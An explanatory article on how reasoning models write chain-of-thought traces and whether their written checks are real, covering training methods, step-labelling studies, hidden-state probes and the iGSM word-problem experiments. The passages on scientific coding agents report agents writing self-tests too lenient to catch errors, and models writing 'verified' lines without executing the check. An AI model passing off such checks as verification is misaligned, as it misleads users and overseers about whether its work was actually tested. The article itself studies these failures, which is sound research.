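# How language models learn to solve problems step by step, and whether they really check their answers

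## What does it mean for a model to check its work?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Since 2024, AI companies have trained some of these models to write out their working before they answer. Researchers call these reasoning models, and they call the written working a reasoning trace or chain of thought. On a mathematics problem, a reasoning model tends to name the unknowns, write equations, compute, and then check the result. These steps are close to the stages that the mathematician George Pólya recommended to students.

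Reasoning models produce good answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus cites their gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open research problem that an OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026. But he thinks scientists are far from settling what the models are doing when they write out their reasoning. The check at the end of a solution is a useful place to examine this, because everyone agrees on what a check is for. A passage that opens with "let me verify" may record a comparison the model made, or the model may have made no comparison and written the phrase because training made it likely at that point in a solution.

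### How a model writes a trace

A model produces its trace one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For a problem x and an output of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product in which every factor depends on what came before:

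p(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model's weights, the very many numbers inside it, fix these probabilities. Training consists of adjusting the weights.

Everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes next. If it writes 115 instead of 125, all later tokens depend on text that contains 115. The model cannot erase the number and can only add more text, such as "wait, that should be 125". A check inside a trace is also more text, and writing the word "verify" does not start a separate checking procedure. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* describes traces in general the same way, as ordinary text that special markers separate from the answer.

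Developers train models to write reasoning traces by three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they take problems with complete worked solutions and adjust the model's weights to make each token of those solutions more probable. According to *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), this gives the model a strong tendency to structure its reasoning in a certain way.

Distillation trains one model, the "student", on example traces written by another, usually stronger model, the "teacher". *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the student can pick up the teacher's long and unnecessary passages along with its skill.

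In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training raises the probability of the reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer. Each problem needs only an answer or a test for it, not a worked solution.

A model can learn to write checks by any of these routes. A fine-tuned model writes them because its training examples contained them. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, and *Native Reasoning Models* notes that the method reinforces any trace that yields a correct one. That includes traces with checks that test nothing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that verification and a sudden increase in the word "wait" appeared during such training, although the reward covered only the answer's correctness and the output's format. This suggests that some checks help, but the reward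 also reinforces habits that merely accompany correct answers.

### The ticket problem

A small example helps show what a check can do. A theatre sells 40 tickets for a total of 405. Adult tickets cost 12 and child tickets cost 7. How many of each did it sell?

A typical trace calls the number of adults a and the number of children c, and writes two equations:

a + c = 40
12a + 7c = 405

Multiplying the first equation by 7 gives 7a + 7c = 280. Subtracting this from the second leaves 5a = 405 − 280 = 125, so a = 25 and c = 40 − 25 = 15. The trace now contains a candidate answer, meaning one the model has reached but not yet given as final. The check follows: 12 × 25 + 7 × 15 = 300 + 105 = 405, which matches the takings.

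Suppose the model miscalculates 405 − 280 as 115. Then 5a = 115, so a = 23 and c = 17. Substituting these values into the second equation gives 276 + 119 = 395, which is 10 short of the takings, so the check reveals the error. Checking only the first equation would have missed it, because the model obtained 17 by subtracting 23 from 40, and the two numbers therefore add up to 40 even though both are wrong.

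A different kind of mistake is possible if the takings of 405 in the problem include a booking fee of 15. The tickets then brought in 390, so 5a = 390 − 280 = 110, and the right answer is 22 adults and 18 children. A solver that overlooks the fee writes the same equations as before and again gets 25 adults and 15 children. Substituting these numbers into its own equation gives 405, so the check passes.

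The arithmetic in this check is correct, since 25 and 15 do satisfy 12a + 7c = 405. But the equation is wrong, and the check assumes it is right. A check is independent of a particular error if it does not reuse the step or assumption where that error may lie. Substituting the answers into the equation is therefore independent of a mistake in the subtraction, but not of a mistake in reading the problem.

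### Which errors each kind of check can expose

Several studies have classified the checks that occur in traces. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "rethink", in which the model changes its strategy, from a "recheck", in which it tests a result it already has by recomputing it, checking constraints, trying cases or testing whether it is optimal. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) matches kinds of check with the failures they typically catch. Five kinds of check are enough for the ticket problem.

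| Kind of check | On the ticket problem | Subtraction slip (23 and 17) | Overlooked fee (25 and 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Put the numbers into both equations | Exposed: 395, not 405 | Missed: 405 |
| Recomputation | Work out 405 − 280 again | Exposed: 125, not 115 | Missed: 125 again |
| Second method | Assume 40 adults, who would pay 480; the surplus of 75, at 5 per child, means 15 children | Exposed: 15 children, not 17 | Missed: 15 again |
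| Estimate or units | Average takings per ticket are about 10.1; equal numbers of adults and children would give 9.5, so adults are in the majority | Missed | Missed |
| Rereading the question | Compare the equations with the wording | Missed | Exposed: the fee is absent |

The estimate works poorly here, but it would expose an answer with the two numbers swapped or prices in the wrong unit. *Think Again or Think Longer?* lists typical errors that this kind of check catches, such as giving hours instead of minutes or a percentage instead of an absolute change.

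Recomputation works best for catching errors that don't recur when the calculation is repeated. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of mathematical agents (models that can call tools such as a calculator), describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet was asked for the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and given a corrupted tool result, 88/5. The model worked out the expression in its own text and got 16, then called the tool again, got 16 again and submitted that answer. If the model had misread the expression, it would have repeated the calculation with the same mistake.

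The same study has an example of a second method, which the researchers call a cross-check. Claude Haiku had to solve x² − 11x + 24 = 0 and received only the root 8 from its tool. It wrote that a quadratic equation typically has two solutions, factored the expression as (x − 3)(x − 8), substituted both roots and submitted 3 and 8. Substituting 8 alone would not have revealed the missing root, because 8 does satisfy the equation.

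A second method can't catch an error in a premise that both methods share. On the ticket problem, the all-adults calculation avoids the faulty subtraction, but like the equations, it uses 405 as the ticket revenue. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) documents this failure in a data pipeline for a satellite catalogue. Two computations with different programming languages and data structures agreed on seven published counts, but three of the counts were wrong, one of them more than four times too high. Both computations imported the same table of constants, which contained a misreading of the source catalogue's status codes.

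AI agents that write scientific software have the same problem. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 completed trials in which agents wrote programs for finite element analysis, a standard method for computing how structures deform, and submitted code that failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of these trials (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an unvalidated assumption or error. Because the sample includes only failures, we can't infer from it how often this happens in agents' work generally.

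Rereading is the only check in the table that exposes the overlooked fee. *Think Again or Think Longer?* describes a version in which the verifier rebuilds the equation from the problem and compares it with the candidate answer. This can catch errors such as using a total where the problem requires a remainder, which is the mistake made with the booking fee.

Rereading helps only if the second reading differs from the first. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) tested a prompt that told a model to reread the problem after writing its equations, revise them if it found a mismatch, and otherwise state "Equations verified." The model wrote that phrase or an equivalent in all 200 outputs and revised nothing, while using about 29% more output tokens. The paper concludes that a model that has committed to a governing equation does not find the error when asked to verify it within the same output. However,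 some of the equations were right from the start, so the lack of revisions doesn't show how often the model missed an error. People can also misread what they check. The first correction to the satellite catalogue was based on the documentation but still misread two codes.

### Executed, used and discriminating checks

The question "does the model really check?" combines three questions, and the answers can differ.

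A written check is any passage that is worded as a check. It is an executed check if the model actually does the comparison or recomputation. Suppose the trace with the subtraction slip ends with "12 × 23 + 7 × 17 = 405, correct." The true sum is 395. A model can write 405 without doing the calculation, because that number is already in the text and is the one that normally ends such a line. When the candidate answer happens to be right, a line written without doing the calculation is true, and a reader cannot tell it from an executed check by looking at it.

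Some studies identify checks by searching traces for set phrases. The list in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) includes "double-check", "sanity check", "order of magnitude" and "physically plausible". This kind of search finds written checks, but it doesn't show which of them the model carried out. The phrases also don't reliably accompany correct answers. At step 10 of the training run in that study, they were more frequent in incorrect traces than in correct ones, but at step 20 they were more frequent in correct traces.

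A check is used if its result can change the final answer. Suppose the model substitutes 23 and 17, correctly obtains 395, notes that this differs from 405, and still answers 23 and 17. The model has executed the check, and the check has separated a wrong answer from a right one, but the model has not used it. A model can also use a check that it has not executed. It may write "= 405, correct" without doing the sum and stop because of that line, when a different number would have made it start again.

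When a check passes, it is hard to tell whether the model used it, because the answer stays the same whether or not the model would have reacted to a failure. Researchers distinguish confirmatory reflection, which leaves a candidate answer unchanged, from corrective reflection, which turns a wrong answer into a right one. Long and colleagues apply the same distinction to intermediate results and class roughly 85 to 95% of rechecks as confirmatory. This is not the share of unused checks, since the model might have reacted if one of these checks had failed. To find out, researchers have to alter the check or plant an error in the trace and see what the model does.

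A discriminating check passes right answers and fails wrong ones much more often than chance would. The check in the overlooked-fee example meets the other two conditions but not this one. The model does the sum, and it would have reworked the problem if the total had not been 405. But the check passes the wrong answer, 25 and 15, and would reject the right one, 22 and 18, because 264 + 126 is 390. This check is good at catching arithmetic slips, but it does worse than chance when the model has overlooked the fee.

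A check can also fail to discriminate because its standard is too loose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prints two replies to a riddle about something that is "dark as night in the morning light", lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then went through the riddle line by line, explaining among other things that a white sugar cube appears dark in coffee. It concluded that the answer fitted nicely. With standards like these, a great many objects would fit. (A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on a coffee bean.)

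Numerical tests can be just as lenient. In one trial in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test for a simulation of a vibrating solid that allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so a program that returned zero everywhere would have passed. The agent's program passed its own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. The researchers found tests too permissive to detect meaningful errors in 11 of the 249 failed trials.

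One way to test whether a check can tell right from wrong is to apply it to something known to be wrong. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of mathematical work by a person directing an AI system, describes negative controls of this kind, which are variants of a computation that should fail. It also describes controls with known answers, which uncovered a defective library routine and a sign error before either could be mistaken for a mathematical finding. For the original ticket problem, a negative control might be 24 adults and 16 children. These numbers fail the takings equation, because they give the wrong total of 400, but they satisfy a + c = 40, so passing a check that uses only the second equation is little evidence that an answer is correct.

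Measurements on working agents show that the three properties can differ widely. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studies ten agents that carry out tasks at the command line. After completing a candidate solution, they attempted to verify it in 99.5% of cases on average. When a check reported an error, the report was correct 92.7% of the time, but the checks missed many wrong solutions. When a check correctly found an error, the agents fixed it in only 49.4% of cases. The last two figures are imperfect measures of discrimination and use, because the first leaves out the errors that checks missed, and the second also depends on whether an agent that acts on a failed check has the skill to fix the error.

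### Whose traces can researchers read?

Deciding whether a model executed or used a check requires at least the full text of the trace, and often the ability to alter it. Open-weight models offer both. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with sufficient hardware can run the model, read every token, edit or shorten the trace, and inspect the numbers inside the model as it writes. These models include the DeepSeek-R1 series and Alibaba's Qwen3. OpenAI's gpt-oss also provides its raw chain of thought, but the company's hosted models do not, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Some developers also return the trace through their paid service, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents for the company's V4 models.

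Users cannot see the raw chain of thought of the strongest closed models. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns it. Users can get a summary written by a separate model, but on recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 this is off by default. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but offers optional summaries. Google also returns only summaries of its Gemini models' thoughts. At least one company has narrowed access over time. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary.

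A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text when the question is whether the model checked its work. "Verified the totals" could fairly describe either a sum the model carried out or a line in which it copied 405 from the problem. Anthropic describes Claude as checking intermediate results and abandoning approaches that fail. This may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot confirm it from the text they receive.

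Most studies of traces therefore use open-weight models. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) leaves out closed models, citing a lack of public access, and studies DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. Long and colleagues analysed four open-weight models, the largest with about 32 billion weights. Whether either study's results carry over to the leading closed models is an open question. Researchers can still study a closed model's visible behaviour: the commands it issues, the tests it writes and the answers it submits. The evidence on Claude in *When Tools Lie* and on GPT-5.6 Luna in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* is of this type.

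## Which steps make up the routine?

### Stages and episodes in human problem solving

The routine is older than language models. Pólya, in *How to Solve It* (1945), divided problem solving into four stages: understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying out the plan and looking back. He begins the first stage with the question "What is the unknown?" and advises the solver to introduce suitable notation and write down the parts of the condition. In the second stage, the solver looks for a connection between the data and the unknown, perhaps by recalling a related problem. Pólya wants the solver to check each step while carrying out the plan, and to check the result and the argument afterwards, if possible by deriving the result differently.

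Pólya gave advice, while the education researcher Alan Schoenfeld recorded what people do when they solve problems aloud. He divided each attempt into episodes of reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying, and drew the episodes on a timeline. His *Learning to think mathematically* (1992) describes more than a hundred videotapes of college and high-school students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose a direction and never reconsidered it. His slides for a talk of the same name describe two students who had to find the largest triangle that fits in a circle. They guessed that it was equilateral and began computing its area, but twenty minutes later they could not say how knowing the area would help. A mathematician on another of Schoenfeld's timelines spent more than half the session making sense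 of a hard problem and commented on his progress throughout.

Schoenfeld also reports the criticism that Pólya's descriptions let a reader recognise a strategy in use but lack the detail that someone new to it would need. "Examine special cases", for instance, covers a dozen or more different techniques, and "check the result" could mean any of the five checks on the ticket problem.

### Labelling 410,991 sentences

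Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, applied Schoenfeld's episodes to language models. Their eight labels are his six episodes, "monitor" for short remarks such as "Hmm" or "Wait", and "answer" for sentences that state a solution. Fifteen models each attempted the same 100 olympiad-level problems, producing 1,500 responses with 410,991 sentences. OpenAI's GPT-5 then gave each sentence one label, using a written guide and the preceding text.

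To test the labeller, the researchers labelled 7,067 sentences by hand. GPT-5 agreed with them on 86.3%. Some of that agreement is luck, because a few labels are very common, so the study also reports kappa, a measure that corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is about 20% for these labels. Kappa is 0.83, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The "verify" label is a little less dependable than this suggests. Human labellers gave that label to 996 (80%) of the 1,249 sentences in the comparison that GPT-5 labelled "verify".

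The ticket problem shows how the two schemes line up with the routine.

| Step of the routine | On the ticket problem | Pólya's stage | Label in Li and colleagues' guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the unknowns | a adults, c children | Understanding | Analyse or implement |
| Writing equations | 12a + 7c = 405 | Understanding, planning | Analyse or implement |
| Computing | 5a = 125, so a = 25 | Carrying out | Implement |
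| Checking | 12 × 25 + 7 × 15 = 405 | Carrying out, looking back | Verify |

Computing and checking clearly match categories in the labelling guide, but naming unknowns and writing equations do not. The guide lists "introducing necessary symbols" under analysis and "setting up basic notations" under implementation. GPT-5's labels differed from the human labels most often between these two categories, with 225 sentences labelled "implement" by GPT-5 and "analyse" by the humans. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of a trace goes into setting up the equations.

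### How much of a trace goes into each step

The next table gives the average share of tokens for the four most informative labels. The last two columns give average token counts per response.

| Model | Analyse | Explore | Implement | Verify | All tokens | Verify tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8% | 9.2% | 36.4% | 10.2% | 9,250 | 940 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.9% | 13.2% | 34.4% | 11.4% | 9,897 | 1,131 |
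| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 25.6% | 11.6% | 36.9% | 10.5% | 12,931 | 1,363 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13.0% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 3.4% | 2,649 | 91 |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning trace) | 22.7% | 2.6% | 40.8% | 4.8% | 690 | 33 |

Computing takes up a fairly similar share of DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-4o's output, but verification takes up about twice as large a share of R1's. The difference is much larger in absolute terms, since R1 writes 940 tokens of verification per problem and GPT-4o writes 33, which is enough for one or two sentences. Qwen3-32B allows a cleaner comparison, because the same model can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Turning reasoning on multiplies its verification tokens by 15.

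The study also includes three reasoning models whose traces are hidden: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their visible answers, verification takes up 4% to 7% of the tokens, close to the share in models without reasoning. These figures don't measure how much checking the hidden traces contain.

To find the order of the steps, Li and colleagues cut every response into 25 equal segments and measured where the tokens with each label fell. Reading drops off almost at once, while analysis and planning fade more slowly. Implementation peaks in the middle. Verification increases steadily towards the end, and the answer follows. Models therefore write checks throughout a solution, as Pólya advised, with more of them near the end. Each curve shows only where one label's tokens are concentrated, so the rise doesn't mean that verification ever takes up more tokens than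 implementation.

Reasoning models also repeat parts of the routine in many short loops. They explore an idea, comment on their progress and explore again, or write a check and then try something new. Models without reasoning mostly go straight to implementation and finish.

Li and colleagues looked for links between these patterns and correct answers in 500 traces from five open-weight models. Traces with a larger share of verification were more likely to end in a correct answer, as were traces where the model checked an answer directly after stating it. Traces where it checked directly after exploring were more likely to end in a wrong answer, and the researchers suggest that these checks come too early, before the model has a definite hypothesis to test. But these are correlations, and hard problems could easily cause both long, hesitant exploration and wrong answers.

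### Similar proportions in students and teachers

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small model that DeepSeek trained on traces from R1. Its proportions of each step are close to R1's, as are those of the versions with 7 and 32 billion weights. Li and colleagues conclude that distillation can pass on the structure of the reasoning as well as the answers.

The resemblance alone is weak evidence for this, because all seven open reasoning models in the study, including those not distilled from R1, use 34 to 38% of their tokens for implementation and 9 to 12% for verification. Qwen-2.5-32B is a better comparison because it comes from the model family that DeepSeek used for the distilled models but has had no reasoning training. It uses 3.4% of its tokens for verification, compared with 10.7% for the distilled model of the same size. Training on R1's traces evidently raised the share.

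Further training can reduce verification again. The study compares R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with three versions that other researchers had trained to write less. One, L1, wrote 75% fewer tokens overall but 85% fewer verification tokens. Another wrote 46% fewer tokens overall and 53% fewer verification tokens, so it kept roughly the original balance. Models trained to write less can therefore differ considerably in how much checking they still write.

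### Why other label sets give other shares

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into eight categories of their own to prepare for experiments on which sentences affect the final answer. They used 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult problems. Active computation made up 32.7% of the sentences, recalling facts 20.1%, planning 15.5%, "uncertainty management" 14.0%, problem setup 2.4% and final answers 0.7%. The other two categories, self-checking and summarising results, together made up less than 15%.

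The computation figure is close to Li and colleagues' 34 to 38%, but Bogdan and colleagues count sentences, while Li and colleagues count tokens. Counting sentences gives more weight to short remarks, because "Wait." counts as much as a line of algebra that can run to dozens of tokens.

The studies also define their categories differently. In Li and colleagues' guide, the question "Did I make a mistake?" counts as verification. Bogdan and colleagues put "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" under uncertainty management, which includes all backtracking, and count a sentence as self-checking only if it confirms or tests an earlier step. Their category for recalled facts includes details of the problem, which helps to explain why so few sentences are labelled as problem setup.

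A third possible reason is that Bogdan and colleagues concentrate on the part of each trace before the model has settled on an answer. They treat the answer as settled once more than 98% of fresh continuations end in the same one. If their counts also cover only this part, they leave out the late stretch where Li and colleagues found verification to be most common.

A fixed list of labels can also miss behaviour that nobody thought to include. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare traces from pairs of reasoning models and propose labels for the differences. The labels, drawn from 12 open models, included writing out the structure of a molecule in text and writing Python functions to solve a mathematics problem. They were usually better than a fixed list for identifying which model had written a trace. On one set of competition mathematics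 problems, though, the fixed list worked about as well for distinguishing the largest Qwen3 model in the study from three smaller models in the same family. Labels like Schoenfeld's may therefore be adequate for mathematics but less so for chemistry or programming.

### Operations in the hidden states

All of these labels describe text. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* whether the operations also differ inside the model. At every token, each layer of a model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model eventually uses to calculate the probabilities for the next token. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5 divide traces from three open-weight models into passages and label them with a scheme based on Pólya's stages. They then built a probe, a small classifier that extracts information from hidden states.

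For an operation such as arithmetic, the probe uses the average hidden state μ₁ of the arithmetic passages and the average μ₀ of all other passages, after compressing the states to a few dimensions. The score of a new passage with compressed state z is its position along the line between these averages:

score = z · (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The researchers summarise the results with AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen passage with the label a higher score than a randomly chosen passage without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's average over eight operations was 0.937. A classifier that saw only which words a passage contained reached 0.849, and one that saw only the passage's position in the trace reached 0.718. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other two models.

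So the hidden states carry more information about the operation than a list of words does. But they also reflect what came before the passage, which the word classifier had no access to, so they don't necessarily carry more than the full text. In fact, GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text. Those labels are approximate. In a test on 84 passages, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human labellers on 64.

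Jeong and colleagues also applied the probes to passages with factual errors, such as wrong arithmetic or a misapplied theorem. The AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.971 for similar passages without errors. A probe can therefore classify a hidden state as arithmetic even when the arithmetic is wrong.

The full scheme includes four kinds of checking: validating a strategy, detecting errors, checking units and testing extreme cases. None of them is among the eight operations in the main analysis, which the researchers restricted to operations that occur often. In Qwen3-8B's traces, these four account for 742 of 15,353 passages, about 5%. Unlike Li and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues have a separate label for turning a statement into an equation, which covers about 6%. Algebra and arithmetic make up 36%. The 5% for checking probably leaves out some checks, since a line that substitutes 25 and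 15 into an equation could equally count as arithmetic.

Bogdan and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish their eight categories, including self-checking. The probe did fairly well, with an average score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect, but the researchers report no comparison with a classifier given only the words.

### What a "verify" label records

A label records what a sentence appears to do. In their guide, Li and colleagues count both "Let me double-check" and "Therefore, the answer is correct" as verification. Jeong and colleagues told their human labellers not to consider whether the mathematics was right. These rules work for studying how traces are organised, but they give a false check the same label as a true one, so the shares count written checks, whether or not the models carried them out.

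Repetition can also raise the share labelled as verification. Chen and colleagues found that smaller Qwen3 models often evaluate the same information repeatedly, in one case restating that the net electric field inside a conductor is zero. The largest model more reliably compared its approach with the conditions of the problem. A labeller that goes sentence by sentence could easily label both habits as verification.

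Li and colleagues found that the share of tokens a model spends on verification can differ greatly between hard and easy problems. On the olympiad problems, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and DeepSeek-R1 both spent about 10%. On 50 grade-school word problems, Qwen spent 55.9% and DeepSeek-R1 spent 8.2%. The researchers suggest that Qwen checks proportionally more when a problem needs little computation. It may instead be repeating itself, and the labels cannot distinguish between these explanations.

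## Do the written variables and equations do the computing?

### Why it helps to write a value down

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, running through its layers once, in order, however hard the problem is. To give the number of adult tickets directly after the question, it would have to set up the equations, subtract 280 from 405 and divide by 5 in a single run. If it writes out the steps, each step gets at least one run. The 125 in "5a = 125" also becomes part of the input, and the model can use it later through attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions in the text.

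This idea predates reasoning models. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the training text gave 9 + 7 = 6 carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 carry 0, then the answer, 86. They trained the models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten digits. The models failed completely on the longer sums without a scratchpad, but with one, performance improved steadily with model size. Nye and colleagues also point out that small inaccuracies in the model's internal numbers are less likely to build up from one step to the next when each digit is written down, because a written digit is either a 6 or a 7, with nothing in between.

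In the same year, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt are enough to make a large model write out its steps, without further training.

Better accuracy alone doesn't show that a model uses the particular values it writes. To test whether it does, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small Qwen model to multiply four-digit numbers with all the partial results written out. They then replaced one number in the working and let the model continue. In one case, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the working for 8,493 × 7, and the model wrote 59,471, the result that follows from the altered carry, instead of the correct 59,451.

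Changing a written value did not always change the result. In a multiplication by 1, the model copied the other number and ignored a carry that the researchers had changed from 0 to 9. Shortcuts like this were the largest group of failures, so the model leaves some written values unused even in a calculation that needs most of the others.

The words around the numbers mattered much less. When Zhu and colleagues removed everything except numbers and symbols from the training examples, the model did about as well as before. But this model had only one procedure to follow, and in an ordinary word problem the wording also helps to select the right number. *Parrot Mind* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) divides solutions into a template, which is nearly the same for all problems of a type, and content, which varies. One of its examples is a traditional Chinese type of problem about chickens and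 rabbits, which has two unknowns, like the ticket problem. A template phrase such as "x = number of" indicates what should come next, and the model fills it in largely by copying from the question.

A model can also compute only a limited amount between one written value and the next. In a puzzle about paths through a grid, Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring intermediate values, so each step took up to three times as much work. The model still got values of one or two digits right, but its accuracy on larger ones fell almost to zero.

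Once the model has written a value, that value stays available even if it is wrong. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes scratchpads as persistent working memory, but notes that they don't check whether each state follows from the one before.

### The iGSM experiments

Knowing everything a model was trained on makes it easier to study how it solves word problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained models from scratch on computer-generated problems. The standard model had 12 layers and about 100 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

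The program first creates a dependency graph, a diagram that shows which quantities are needed to compute which others. It then describes the graph in English, with one sentence for each directly specified quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question about the value of one quantity. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small. Only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 17 + 13 gives 7 rather than 30. The researchers call the dataset iGSM, after GSM8K.

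The short example asks how many backpacks Central High has. Backpacks are either school daypacks or messenger backpacks. Each dance studio has 17 daypacks, and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of these two numbers. Each film studio also has daypacks, and their number is the sum of 12, its number of messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High. Two more sentences describe another school, Riverview High.

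Every sentence of the solution follows the template "Define [param] as X; [intermediate steps]; so X = ...". The example takes seven operations:

| Letter | Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Daypacks in each dance studio | Given | 17 |
| W | Messenger backpacks in each film studio | Given | 13 |
| B | Film studios at Central High | p + W = 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 |
| R | Intermediate sum for the next line | W + B = 13 + 7 = 20 | 20 |
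| g | Daypacks in each film studio | 12 + R = 12 + 20 = 32 | 9 |
| w | All backpacks in each film studio | g + W = 9 + 13 = 22 | 22 |
| c | Backpacks at Central High | B × w = 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 |

The solution shows only the remainders, as in B = p + W = 17 + 13 = 7. No sentence in the problem defines w or c, so the model has to infer that daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks, and that the school's total is the number of film studios times the number of backpacks in each.

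The program picks the letters at random from the 52 upper-case and lower-case letters, so a model can't learn in training what B stands for. It has to find B's definition and value earlier in the text. B has the same role as a and c in the ticket problem.

Ye and colleagues mention in a footnote that models were more accurate when each sentence named the quantity before the intermediate steps rather than after them. They don't report the size of the difference or explain it. Naming the quantity first plausibly helps because it specifies what the rest of the sentence has to compute. If the sentence started with R = W + B, the model would have to choose a sum before the text showed what the sum was for.

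The researchers split every calculation into operations on two numbers to make the arithmetic easier. In the row for R, for example, 12 + 13 + 7 becomes 13 + 7 = 20 and then 12 + 20. They note that even GPT-4 could make mistakes on 3 × (4 + 10) + 12 × (5 + 6) without a calculator.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) gives a reason why adding several numbers at once is difficult in ordinary arithmetic. Models write the digits of a sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left. The paper finds that models look only one digit ahead when they add. For 147 + 255, such a model adds the tens digits, 4 and 5, gets 9, predicts no carry and writes 3 for the hundreds. But the units produce a carry that turns the 9 into 10, so the correct answer is 402. With two numbers, looking one digit ahead can fail only when the next digits add up to 9. With three numbers, the incoming carry can be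 as large as 2, so it can also fail when they add up to 8, 18 or 19.

The trained models solved about 99% of new problems of the same difficulty. A program checked every calculation and dependency in the solution as well as the final answer. After training on problems of up to 21 operations, the standard model also solved 96.0% of problems with 28 operations and 84.3% of those with 32. No test problem shared its solution pattern with a training problem, so the model can't have succeeded by reproducing memorised patterns.

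### The plan that the model doesn't write

The two sentences about Riverview High are irrelevant to the question, and the solution never mentions the quantities they define. Ye and colleagues' models also learned to leave out unnecessary quantities, and their correct solutions to standard test problems contained almost none. Yet the training solutions start directly with the first quantity, without reasoning backwards from the question ("I need c, so I need B and w"). To start with the right quantity, the model must already have worked out which ones matter.

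To look for this information, the researchers stopped the model at the end of the question, appended the name of a quantity and trained a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the answer depends on that quantity. They left the model's weights unchanged, apart from a small adjustment to how it reads its input. The probe was right 99.6% of the time on problems with 21 operations and 95.5% of the time on problems with 32. The same procedure did much worse on an untrained model, so the information must have come from the model's training rather than the probe's.

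A successful probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not that the model uses it. The model's mistakes provide better evidence. In a harder test, when the problem stayed the same but the question asked for a different quantity, about half of the correct solutions contained an unnecessary quantity. Before the model had written anything, the probe had classified 1,196 of the 1,566 unnecessary quantities in the hardest version (76%) as necessary, although it was right about 92% of all quantities in that test. The model seems to have computed many of these quantities because its internal plan wrongly included them.

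The link is weaker for wrong answers. Another probe tested, before each sentence of the solution, whether a quantity was both necessary and ready to be computed. In wrong solutions to problems with 32 operations, this probe was wrong about the first faulty quantity in 354 of 671 cases (53%), compared with an overall error rate of under 2%. So about half of these failures coincided with an error in the hidden state, and the probe would not have predicted the rest.

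Planning without writing also depends on the number of layers. A model with 20 narrow layers solved 87.4% of the problems with 32 operations, while a model about twice as large, with four wide layers, solved 27.3%. Probes suggest this is because early layers identify the quantities closest to the question and later layers identify those further back in the chain. Ye and colleagues say a model would need less depth if the training solutions spelled out the backward reasoning.

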